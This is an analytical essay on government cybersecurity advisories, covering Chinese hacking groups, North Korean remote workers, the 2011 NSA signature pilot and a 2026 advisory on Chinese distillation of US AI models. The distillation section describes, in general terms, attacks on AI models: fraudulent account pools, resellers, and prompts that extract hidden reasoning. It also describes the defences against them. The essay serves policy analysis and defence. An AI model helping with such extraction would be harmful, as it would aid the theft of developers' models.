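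On August 26, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a US military unit that works against foreign hackers, issued a 36-page advisory titled *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*. It attributes the group to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company with business ties to units of China's Ministry of State Security. The company operates much like a supplier of hacking equipment. Its QScan system searches the internet for machines with known weaknesses, and on one day in 2024 it processed more than two million scanning and break-in tasks. Its QTRouter network passes an attacker's traffic through hijacked home routers and similar devices, so the attack seems to come from an ordinary address near the victim.

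The advisory's clear explanation of this division of labor should stay useful for years. A security team that knows about QTRouter will not trust a login merely because it comes from a local address. The timeline lists 14 software flaws and when the group used each one, so a company that ran an affected product can search its records for that period. Three of the flaws, all in an Ivanti product, were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before the manufacturer had a fix.

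The agencies list more than 300 internet addresses as indicators, with the dates they first and last saw most of them in use, but mark only about a dozen as still active. The group used about sixty of the hundred or so addresses tied to QScan for roughly a month before moving on. A company that blocked the whole list on publication day would have stopped little. The list is much more useful for searching old logs for signs that the group has already been inside. The agencies advise companies to vet the addresses before blocking them, and some may now belong to harmless users.

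The editing was careless in places. The address of one control server differs between the text and the table of indicators, the agencies date their first sighting of another address to 2027, and a few addresses have a last sighting earlier than the first. A security team that copied the tables straight into its firewall would include these errors.

The advisory contains no signatures. It gives fingerprints for one family of botnet software, which controls a network of hijacked devices, but none for the remote-control programs that the group installs in victims' networks. It does not name private victims, who include defense contractors, a biotechnology company and a maker of security devices. It says the hackers have been "heavily researching and integrating AI into their processes" for two years but gives no details. The targets it describes include a semiconductor company and universities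 but no AI developers. It recommends installing updates, keeping secrets off public web pages, isolating critical systems from devices at the network's edge, and searching for the indicators. NSA (2026), the agency's press release, recommends much the same.

Agencies can release more detail once an operation is over. For example, the timeline quotes a complaint that a healthcare organization sent to the hackers' Gmail account in August 2020: "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Investigators had evidently obtained the account's mail, presumably with a court order. Publishing the quotation while they were still watching the account would have been reckless.

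The timeline starts in May 2018 with a failed attempt on the Department of Energy, and the oldest indicators date from 2017. The FBI had been investigating the group's infrastructure since 2018, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. So up to eight years passed between the first evidence and the advisory, although the FBI surely didn't understand the whole system at the start. At least one company knew much of it before the public did. Researchers at the telecom company Lumen had tracked the group for more than 18 months and worked with the FBI on it for about a year, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

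Other Chinese botnets ran for shorter periods before they were disrupted. Uren (2026) noted in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the KV botnet was active from at least February 2022 until the US government disrupted it in December 2023, and that Raptor Train lasted from May 2020 to September 2024. Lumen discovered both.

The Justice Department also overstated the damage at first. On August 26 it called NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and other bodies "victims" of the group, but two days later it changed this to "targets", according to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026). The FBI's affidavit stated that the attempt on NASA had failed because the agency had already patched the software. This is probably the most useful detail in the case for readers deciding how to protect their own systems, because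 NASA did not need to know who QTFY was to keep it out.

### How late the Salt Typhoon warning came

The QTFY case does not show when officials first warned companies in private. The record is clearer for Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers broke into telecom companies and other networks around the world. The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on the campaign, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide*, on August 27, 2025.

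| Event | Date | Time before the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest activity, according to SiliconANGLE | 2019 | about six years |
| Earliest activity behind the advisory's list of addresses | August 2021 | four years |
| First press reports of break-ins at US internet providers | late September 2024 | eleven months |
| FBI and CISA state that they have notified affected companies | October 25, 2024 | ten months |
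| Public guidance on securing telecom networks | early December 2024 | almost nine months |

The agencies wrote that the hackers had been active since at least 2021, while SiliconANGLE (2025) said they began in 2019 or earlier. The dates may differ because each source attributes different activity to the group, since security companies use names such as GhostEmperor and RedMike for overlapping sets of activity. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, publicly described GhostEmperor in 2021.

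The date of the first private notice is missing too. In their October 2024 statement, the FBI and CISA wrote that they had notified affected companies immediately after the FBI identified the activity, but gave no date. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said in January 2025 that her staff had found the same hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the telecom break-ins. Companies that received the early notices therefore had some information that others lacked for at least ten months. How much of the eventual advisory's content they received early is unknown.

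About ten weeks after the first press reports, public guidance issued in December 2024 explained how telecom engineers could lock down their routers. The specific material came last, in the 2025 advisory. According to CISA (2025), the advisory is based on investigations in several countries through July 2025, so it came out within weeks of the latest evidence. It lists about ninety addresses and includes signatures for two of the hackers' file-transfer tools and for attacks on one Cisco flaw. It also describes small habits that are hard to find without such help. For example, the hackers often added their own addresses to a router's list of permitted addresses under the name "access-list 20," and they opened remote-login services on port numbers that followed a pattern.

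AI developers could use much of this, because they run routers and remote-access gateways like other organizations. The agencies warned that the hackers may attack such devices, whoever owns them, to get into other networks.

The agencies acknowledged in the advisory that they lacked information about how the hackers first get in, calling this "a critical information gap" and asking victims to send details. A secret briefing in August 2025 would probably not have filled that gap, unless one agency was keeping the answer from the others. The agencies also warned that the hackers sometimes break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to see whether anybody has noticed them, so a confidential warning could reach the hackers the same day if the recipient discussed it by email.

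### North Korean remote workers

Some advisories warn employers about the people they might hire. In May 2022, the State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that North Korea was sending thousands of skilled programmers to find remote jobs under false names, with much of the pay going to the government and its weapons programs. The FBI and South Korean officials added more warning signs in October 2023. The signs in the two documents include an applicant who avoids video calls, asks for payment in cryptocurrency, or wants the work laptop sent to an address that doesn't match his identity documents.

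In January 2025 the FBI warned that some of these workers had begun copying their employers' code repositories to personal accounts and demanding money to keep the code private. AI companies have reason to worry about this, because their training code may be nearly as valuable as their weights, and a remote engineer may need access to it.

The AI industry has already faced this danger. In June 2025, the Justice Department described a scheme in which a North Korean worker's accomplice got into the systems of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and accessed export-controlled technical data. That August, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to pass job interviews and to do the work once hired. Anthropic detected this by monitoring its own users, and no government agency was better placed to notice it.

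Agencies have little reason to keep their warnings about North Korean job applicants secret, apart from the names of particular applicants. Recruiters need to know the warning signs, and publishing them does the agencies almost no harm, although North Korean applicants can read the list and practice their video calls. The warnings have had a mixed effect. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean programmer in July 2024 after four video interviews, more than two years after the first advisory. Its security team caught him when his new laptop began loading malicious software. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops that let North Koreans work at more than 300 American companies.

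### Receiving a warning and acting on it

The agencies wrote that Salt Typhoon's hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and they had not seen the hackers use any zero-days. The advisory lists five flaws, the oldest a Cisco flaw from 2018. All five were already in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list that CISA has kept since November 2021 of flaws that hackers have used in real attacks. Federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws on the list by set deadlines, and anyone else can use it for free to decide what to fix first.

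Several companies have measured how quickly organizations fix flaws in the catalog. Bitsight, which sells security ratings, examined the internet-facing systems of 1.4 million organizations and reported in 2024 that the median time to fix a cataloged flaw was 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the cataloged flaws after a patch became available, and that 8 percent were still open after a year. Its 2025 edition found that organizations had fully fixed about 54 percent of 17 flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, over the year, with a median time of 32 days.

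The figures differ mostly because the samples differ. Bitsight scans organizations of all kinds from the outside, many of them without security staff, while Verizon uses data from customers of scanning companies, who already pay someone to find their flaws. Bitsight's comparison also cannot prove that the catalog speeds up repairs, since flaws that hackers are using also get attention from the press and the manufacturer. But all three studies show that many organizations leave flaws unfixed for weeks after a public warning that hackers are using them.

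Patching within weeks can be too slow. In May 2024, QTFY used a flaw in Check Point's gateways to steal data from more than 300 organizations in the United States and abroad. Check Point released its fix only in the last days of that month, so a company that patched at the median speed in Verizon's data would have been far too late. That September, the group used Ivanti zero-days, which even the most diligent company could not have patched in time. A private warning could have helped in both cases if anyone in government had known about the attacks as they happened, but the advisory does not establish that anyone did.

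None of the studies reports separately on AI developers. The largest developers have the money and staff to patch within days, and they would gain more from earlier warnings than a typical company would. A small laboratory may resemble the water utilities that Uren describes, which often know what to fix but lack the people to do it. Such a firm could make better use of an engineer on loan than of secret warnings.

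### Whether the supply of advisories is secure

CISA, which runs the catalog and has helped write many of the joint advisories, shrank in 2025. It had about 3,400 employees at the start of the year. By the government shutdown that autumn, the Department of Homeland Security counted about 2,540 and planned to keep only 889 of them working during the shutdown. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting CISA by about $495 million and roughly 1,000 positions. CISA also stopped funding the center that shares threat information among state and local governments. The CVE program assigns the numbers that advisories use to identify software flaws, and CISA renewed its contract in April 2025 only when it was about to expire.

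CISA did not co-author the QTFY advisory, though it had been among the leading authors on Salt Typhoon a year earlier. Its absence may mean little. The FBI led the QTFY investigation, and the agencies did not explain how they chose the authors. CISA was still publishing in 2026, including the guidance on AI agents, and the QTFY advisory refers readers to CISA's tools for removing intruders.

Other publishers could replace part of what CISA does. The FBI and NSA can evidently issue a long advisory without it, and agencies in a dozen other countries signed the Salt Typhoon advisory. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), a monthly summary from the European Union's cybersecurity service, drew on 385 public reports. Private companies such as Lumen find much of the activity first. The catalog and the routine work of telling thousands of small organizations about it would be harder to replace,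 since no company can set deadlines for federal agencies.

A weaker CISA would make public information scarcer, but that might not make warnings for members more valuable, because the government would need experienced analysts from the same shrinking pool to write them. In September 2026, agencies issued an ordinary public advisory directly to AI companies on the distillation of American models.

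## The September 2026 advisory on the distillation of American AI models

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, a joint advisory to AI developers numbered AA26-251A. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by sending them millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. The advisory is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so any developer can read it, whether or not it has made safety commitments.

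### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another model, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized the method in a 2015 paper, using it to transfer the knowledge of a group of models to a single one.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then picking one. Given the words "The capital of Australia is," a good teacher model might give Canberra 95 percent, Sydney 4 percent and "banana" almost nothing. A student model that receives all these numbers learns more than one that receives only the word Canberra, because the numbers also show which mistakes are reasonable. Training adjusts the student to minimize the sum of −p log q over all possible words, where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. The sum is lowest when the two models'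 probabilities match.

A rival that uses the teacher as an ordinary customer usually can't see the probabilities. It sends questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model, and gets back only text. The sum then reduces to −log q for the one word the teacher picked, the same quantity developers minimize when they train models on any text. So the rival needs a great many answers, and it has to choose questions that bring out the abilities its own model lacks. The best answers include the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out step by step, because the student can learn the method along with the result. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, covers another approach. A rival can ask a strong model to grade other models' answers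 and explain each grade, then train on the explanations.

Distillation yields only an imitation of the model, but it leaves the developer with much better evidence than a theft of the weights, in which the thief tries to stay out of the developer's logs. Distillers have to send every question to servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. The developer therefore often sees more of the attack than an intelligence agency does, at least until the answers reach the rival's own computers.

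### Legitimate distillation and the conduct in dispute

Developers routinely distill their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, and the agencies called the technique "legitimate and useful" in AI research. They objected to the Chinese companies' methods, which they said broke the American developers' terms of use and got around rules that limit where customers can buy access. The methods they described include buying access through resellers that hide the real customer, pooling large numbers of accounts, spreading requests over several services, and writing prompts that make a model reveal reasoning its developer hides.

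Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar distinction in July. He defended distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" meant to steal American technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorized data collection, according to Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Meta made the point again in August, when it released a model called Muse Glimmer and highlighted its use of distillation in training.

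A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American developers had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Some of the developers would also be awkward plaintiffs. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. xAI's Grok is among the models the agencies now list as targets. American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

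### From the February accusations to the July statement

OpenAI raised the problem long before the government did. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for its cheap and capable R1 model, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation and that it was investigating DeepSeek.

The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" using new, better-disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so many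 of the accounts would have looked ordinary on their own. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026).

The White House responded on April 23 with NSTM-4, a memo from Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China, but named no company. The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* quotes his four commitments. The administration would share information with US AI companies about such attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved." It would also help companies coordinate their defenses, develop best practices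 with them, and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the timing was delicate because Trump was about to visit Beijing. The State Department nevertheless reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The US government may therefore have named the companies to foreign officials before it named them in public documents.

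In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts against Claude, Caixin reported. In July, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

### What the agencies published

The agencies wrote in September that the six companies had taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since at least late 2024, and gave details for each company.

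| Company | Period | American models named | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | twelve, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | eighteen, from the same four developers | software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | several Claude models and GPT-5 | software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
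| MiniMax | late 2025 | several Claude and Gemini models | reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | several Claude and GPT-5 models | coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | step-by-step reasoning |

Some entries in the lists cannot be right as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when at most three of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released later, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period had ended. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which is hard to call stolen because OpenAI released it for anyone to download and build on. The list also counts one Google image model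 twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. These slips do not undermine the main accusation, but they suggest that somebody compiled the lists in a hurry from several sources.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The data would not have cost much to buy. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so even ten billion tokens at full price would have cost $150,000. The omitted cost is large only if it includes what the American developers spent building the models that produced the data, which the agencies did not estimate.

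For detection, the agencies recommended looking at how accounts behave. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the main signs:

- use around the clock, without the idle periods of a human customer
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- an unusual balance between use through subscriptions and use through the API
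- groups of accounts that act in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in the data that identify a customer

Because these signs describe methods, they should stay useful longer than a list of hostile addresses would. An account that runs day and night gives a distiller about three times as many answers as one used only during office hours. A distiller who knows the signs and wants to look human will need about three times as many accounts to get the same number of answers, which costs money.

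The agencies told American AI companies to take three steps immediately: detect and block suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly change the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence with other model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that sell access to many models through one connection. Sharing matters because the Chinese companies spread their requests across providers so that none sees a whole campaign. The agencies suggested exchanging indicators such as network addresses and domains, along with query volumes and timing patterns.

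The agencies' most cautious statement was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." In US intelligence reports, "likely" normally means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. If the agencies have intercepted messages on the subject, this is the statement those messages would support. The messages would not help a security engineer, however, because the same accounts need blocking whether or not an official in Beijing knows about them.

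### How much came from the companies

Much of the advisory had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The post described how resellers spread traffic over networks of fake accounts, including one that ran more than 20,000 at the same time. Anthropic also wrote that MiniMax shifted its traffic within 24 hours when a new Claude model came out, and that DeepSeek's prompts got Claude to write out its reasoning. The agencies published both of these points in September and, according to SecureWorld, cited industry disclosures about the fake accounts. Anthropic had accused three of the six companies in the February post and named Alibaba in June.

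The new material mostly broadened the list of companies involved. It included StepFun and Z.AI, which Anthropic had not accused in February. The lists of targets cover four American developers, none of which can see requests to the others' models, so the agencies must have combined several companies' records or used sources of their own. The agencies also described practices that look more like information from inside a business than patterns in request logs. For example, StepFun organized its access around pools of employees' accounts, and MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development.

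The advisory's claims about how the answers were used are the most likely to rest on secret intelligence. A developer's logs contain a customer's questions but don't show which model the customer later trained on the replies. The agencies nevertheless stated that data from GPT-4o went into Moonshot's Kimi-K2 and data from Fable 5 into Kimi-K3. They might have learned this from sources in China, or inferred it from the timing of releases or similarities between the models. Anthropic had already learned a good deal without secret sources. It reported in February that it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers by examining data attached to their requests.

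The companies therefore probably supplied most of what a defender can use, and the government added wider coverage and its authority. Caixin wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly championed the investigation. That does not make the accusations false, but it means the advisory can't count as independent confirmation of everything the two companies had claimed. The advisory may also confirm less than it seems to about how central distillation is, because the agencies called it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development but did not estimate how much worse the models would be without it. The Just Security article had pointed out in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

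### Who knew before September

If officials kept the promise in NSTM-4, American developers received some of this information before everyone else. The government already had information about the campaigns on April 23, so a company that officials briefed that day would have had a 138-day lead over the public. The lead must have been shorter for some findings. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 in June 2026, so officials could hardly have warned anyone in April that Moonshot was copying the model, and Kratsios announced that accusation in July.

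Officials do not seem to have described any such briefing in public. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum on national security and AI told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. Agencies could naturally use such relationships to give private warnings, but the memorandum's deadline for developing partnerships with the companies was October 3, almost a month after the advisory. The Just Security article, written after the April memo, urged CISA and the intelligence agencies to start helping the laboratories with detection, which suggests that its author knew of little such help at the time.

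There is better evidence of sharing among the companies themselves. By the time of the April memo, American developers had recently begun to exchange information on distillation attempts, according to Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*. Some of this went through the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the exchange was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law let them tell each other. Competitors that share information about customers may look as if they are colluding. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar worry about cybersecurity by announcing that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing, and the Just Security article called for the same assurance for distillation.

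Under NSTM-4, any US AI company was eligible for whatever private warnings the government gave, regardless of its safety practices. Kratsios promised the information to US AI companies in general and mentioned no safety commitment, so even a careful developer in Paris or Toronto was not eligible.

### What publication changed

The September advisory ended that difference for the information it contained. A small European laboratory, or a cloud provider that rents out other companies' models, could check its customers against the detection signs on the day the agencies released them. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* reported that the agencies also wanted cloud providers and aggregators to join the defense. Many of those businesses have no close ties to American intelligence, so a secret briefing would not have reached them. Two days after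 the release, WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) passed the warning on to water utilities, well outside the AI industry.

The accused companies could also read the advisory. They now know what behavior American developers watch for, which of their campaigns the agencies had noticed, and, from what the advisory left out, which ones the agencies may have missed. The damage was probably small, because Anthropic had published its main findings seven months earlier and companies whose accounts keep being shut down already know they have been noticed. The agencies wrote that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they get for signs of countermeasures.

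Officials also wanted the accusations to be public. Kratsios had promised in April to look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, and a government cannot easily punish or embarrass a company in secret. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of companies that extract American models and would allow sanctions against them. The Next Web observed in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that governments often publish accusations in this form shortly before they discuss sanctions. Distillation is therefore a poor subject for an exclusive benefit, because officials who want to accuse China in public can keep less information for members.

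### Altering answers in secret

The advice to change the answers given to suspected distillers attracted the most criticism. A student model learns best from consistent examples. If the developer's model varies its style, shortens its reasoning, or reaches the correct result by a different route each time, the student has a weaker pattern to copy. The agencies also suggested sending suspects to a less capable model without telling them. A distiller whose account was openly blocked would move to another one, but a distiller who doesn't know about the change may spend months training on inferior data.

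The agencies wanted developers to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which could otherwise produce false test results. To do so, a developer has to know who these people are, but safety researchers may send thousands of similar questions from new accounts, as distillers do. A company that automates its customer service may do the same. The Next Web objected that the agencies were advising companies to give worse service to customers against whom they had proved nothing, and that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get poorer answers with no way of knowing. SecureWorld added that publishing the advice gives every legitimate heavy user a reason to wonder about the answers they receive.

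The objection is strong when the developer acts only on suspicion, because good customers also use models heavily. It is weaker when the developer has solid evidence, such as accounts traced to a rival laboratory. Help Net Security also lists the option of differential privacy, in which the developer adds controlled noise to the model's outputs. The developer then does not have to judge each customer, but the noise can make the model less accurate and less useful for everyone.

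### China's denial and doubts about the plan

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the September accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. In April, the embassy had called the White House's accusations "pure slander". None of the six companies answered requests for comment. The Chinese side therefore hasn't answered any of the technical claims in detail, and outsiders cannot check most of them because the logs belong to the American companies.

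Several American commentators accept the accusations but doubt that the response will work. Uren wrote after the April memo that the promised measures were reasonable and would make some difference, but resembled those that had failed against twenty years of Chinese theft of intellectual property. He expected Chinese laboratories to work around them because the technology matters so much to them. He preferred tighter export controls on advanced chips, noting that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Chinese-made Huawei processors. Export controls would also hinder Chinese laboratories that have never distilled an American model.

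The Just Security article favors penalties more strongly, arguing that private defenses alone cannot change the incentives of Chinese laboratories, which gain a great deal from distillation and risk little. It supports export restrictions on the companies responsible, followed by financial sanctions if needed. It also acknowledges that this approach is weakened once one laboratory releases a downloadable model trained on answers from American models, because others can then build on it without querying Claude or GPT.

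Moonshot's case suggests that a lack of information is not the victims' main problem. Anthropic knew by February that Moonshot was distilling its models, yet by the agencies' account Moonshot still took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 a few months later. Anthropic's defenses may well have limited the losses, but the company would have learned nothing new from a secret warning in the spring that Moonshot was a threat. It could have made better use of a list of the accounts and addresses that other developers had just caught, delivered in time for its systems to block them. The agencies recommended exchanges of this kind but, as SecureWorld noted, did not say who would run them or what legal protection the participants would have.

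## The 2011 pilot that gave defense contractors classified signatures

In a 2011 pilot, the NSA gave internet carriers classified signatures, which are technical traces that security systems can block at once. The carriers used them to protect about twenty defense contractors. Anthropic could have used this kind of help against Moonshot. The Pentagon commissioned Carnegie Mellon University to evaluate the pilot, and the evaluators counted how often the signatures caught something the companies would otherwise have missed, which outsiders can seldom measure.

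### How the pilot worked

Defense contractors keep weapon designs on ordinary company networks, and foreign hackers had been copying the designs for years. William Lynn, then the deputy defense secretary, said in August 2011 that defense companies had lost terabytes of data over the previous decade, including details of avionics and satellite communications (Miles, 2011, *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*). The Pentagon had launched the pilot that May with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

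The NSA had collected signatures of malicious software through its intelligence work. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink checked the contractors' traffic against these signatures. The companies quarantined incoming emails that matched a signature and redirected traffic headed for malicious sites, ExecutiveGov reported, citing the Washington Post. Redirection helps even after a break-in, because a malicious program inside a network usually has to contact its operators for instructions.

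The contractors paid the carriers for this service and did not have to handle the signatures themselves. This suits an agency worried about leaks, because only a few carriers need cleared staff and secure rooms, and contractors' employees can't leak signatures they never see. It also kept the government away from the contractors' email. Lynn stressed that officials were not monitoring, intercepting or storing private communications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *DoD to expand pilot program that shares classified threat intelligence with industry*.

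Accounts of the pilot's size differ. EPIC, a privacy organization, counted fifteen contractors, later reports gave seventeen, and Lynn spoke of about twenty companies. Lynn may have been counting seventeen contractors and the three carriers.

### Two detections out of 52

The Pentagon shared the Carnegie Mellon study with Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it, so its findings are known mainly through the Washington Post's report. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, a digest of that report, the researchers concluded that carriers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that the government could help protect private networks without monitoring them directly. They expected companies with less mature defenses to benefit most. But early on the signatures were "stale when deployed", and in many cases they stopped only what the companies could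 have blocked themselves.

ExecutiveGov cited a more precise figure from the Post, that two of 52 detected cases of malicious activity came from NSA data the companies did not already have. That is about 4 percent, but if the 52 cases were a random sample of a longer run of attacks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 13 percent. It is also unclear whether NSA signatures matched the other 50 cases. If they did, the NSA and the contractors were mostly detecting the same attacks. If not, the contractors were catching attacks that the NSA's signatures missed.

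Signatures go stale because they take a long time to deploy. The NSA has to find a malicious file, write a rule that recognizes it, make sure the rule won't reveal how the agency got the file, and send the rule to the carriers over a classified connection. The carriers then have to test and install it. By then the hackers may have changed the file, often without knowing anyone had noticed it.

The contractors were also unusually well informed before the pilot began. The Pentagon had been exchanging threat information with large contractors for several years, so some of the data they "already had" may have come from the government. In that case, the low count would partly reflect earlier sharing.

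### Lynn's hundreds of stopped intrusions

Lynn, who called the intelligence the "special sauce," had described the pilot very differently five months before the study reached Congress. About midway through the 90-day trial, he told an industry audience that it had already revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions.

Both accounts could be true, because Lynn and the researchers were probably counting different things. If hackers send the same infected attachment to 300 employees of one contractor, a carrier that quarantines every copy can report 300 stopped attempts, while a researcher may record one case. A carrier may also use an NSA signature to stop an email that the contractor's own filter would have caught a moment later. That email would count toward Lynn's total but not toward the researchers' two cases. Lynn's remark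 about signatures is also ambiguous, because "we" may have meant the Pentagon, and a signature new to officials need not have been new to the contractors.

Lynn was also arguing for a larger program, so he had a reason to pick the more impressive measure. His numbers may be right, but they cannot show what the contractors would have missed without the NSA.

Security specialists disagreed about the study too. John Pescatore, then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, wrote in *NewsBites* (2012), a newsletter from the security training company SANS, that intelligence agencies and the military are generally no better than private industry at blocking attacks, though they are better at following attackers. Alan Paller, research director at SANS, replied that the pilot had been quite successful for contractors that did not sell security services. He wrote that large security providers already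 knew some of the NSA's signatures but were not using them to block attacks on the rest of the industry.

Paller gave no figures, but his account fits the finding that companies with weaker defenses gained most. A signature that Lockheed Martin's security team has known for months is still new to a maker of aircraft parts with one network administrator. If the researchers treated a signature as known whenever any contractor knew it, their count understates what the weaker companies gained. Outsiders can't check this without the full study.

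The 52 cases leave out attacks that neither the NSA's signatures nor the contractors' own tools noticed, which no evaluator could have counted. The count also gives each case the same weight, although one of the two extra detections could have saved a weapon design and the other could have been routine criminal malware. And because the carriers filtered email and traffic to malicious sites, the trial could not show how much secret intelligence helps against a bribed employee or equipment that a spy tampered with before delivery.

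### The contractors that left

Five of the 17 contractors withdrew during the trial, and one carrier left when it ended, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). A Pentagon spokesman said the five had chosen to move their resources to "other corporate priorities." Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber pilot dropout rate signals trouble ahead* (2012) suggested that taking part was too burdensome.

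Buyers of secret information usually have to decide whether to pay before they see it, a problem Arrow described. These five companies had already used the signatures when they decided to stop paying for them. But four of the five were considering a return to a modified version of the program, in which the government would send them signatures directly instead of through the carriers. So they probably saw some value in the data and objected to the cost or the middleman. Direct delivery would suit a contractor with its own security staff, but it would also give many more people access to the secrets.

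The head of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense organization, acknowledged some early shortcomings in how the Pentagon shared the data. He said the Pentagon had since applied the lessons and that industry benefits from the arrangement because companies do not always see attacks coming, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD How To Better...*.

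### From a contractors' pilot to a service for any American organization

The government expanded the program despite the study. DHS took over the leading role in January 2012, and its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2012) describes the next trial as an extension of the first. On May 11, 2012, the Pentagon made its own program permanent and added more classified information, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In his February 2013 order on sharing threat reports, Obama also told DHS to extend the signature service, by then called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, to all 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, such as dams and banks.

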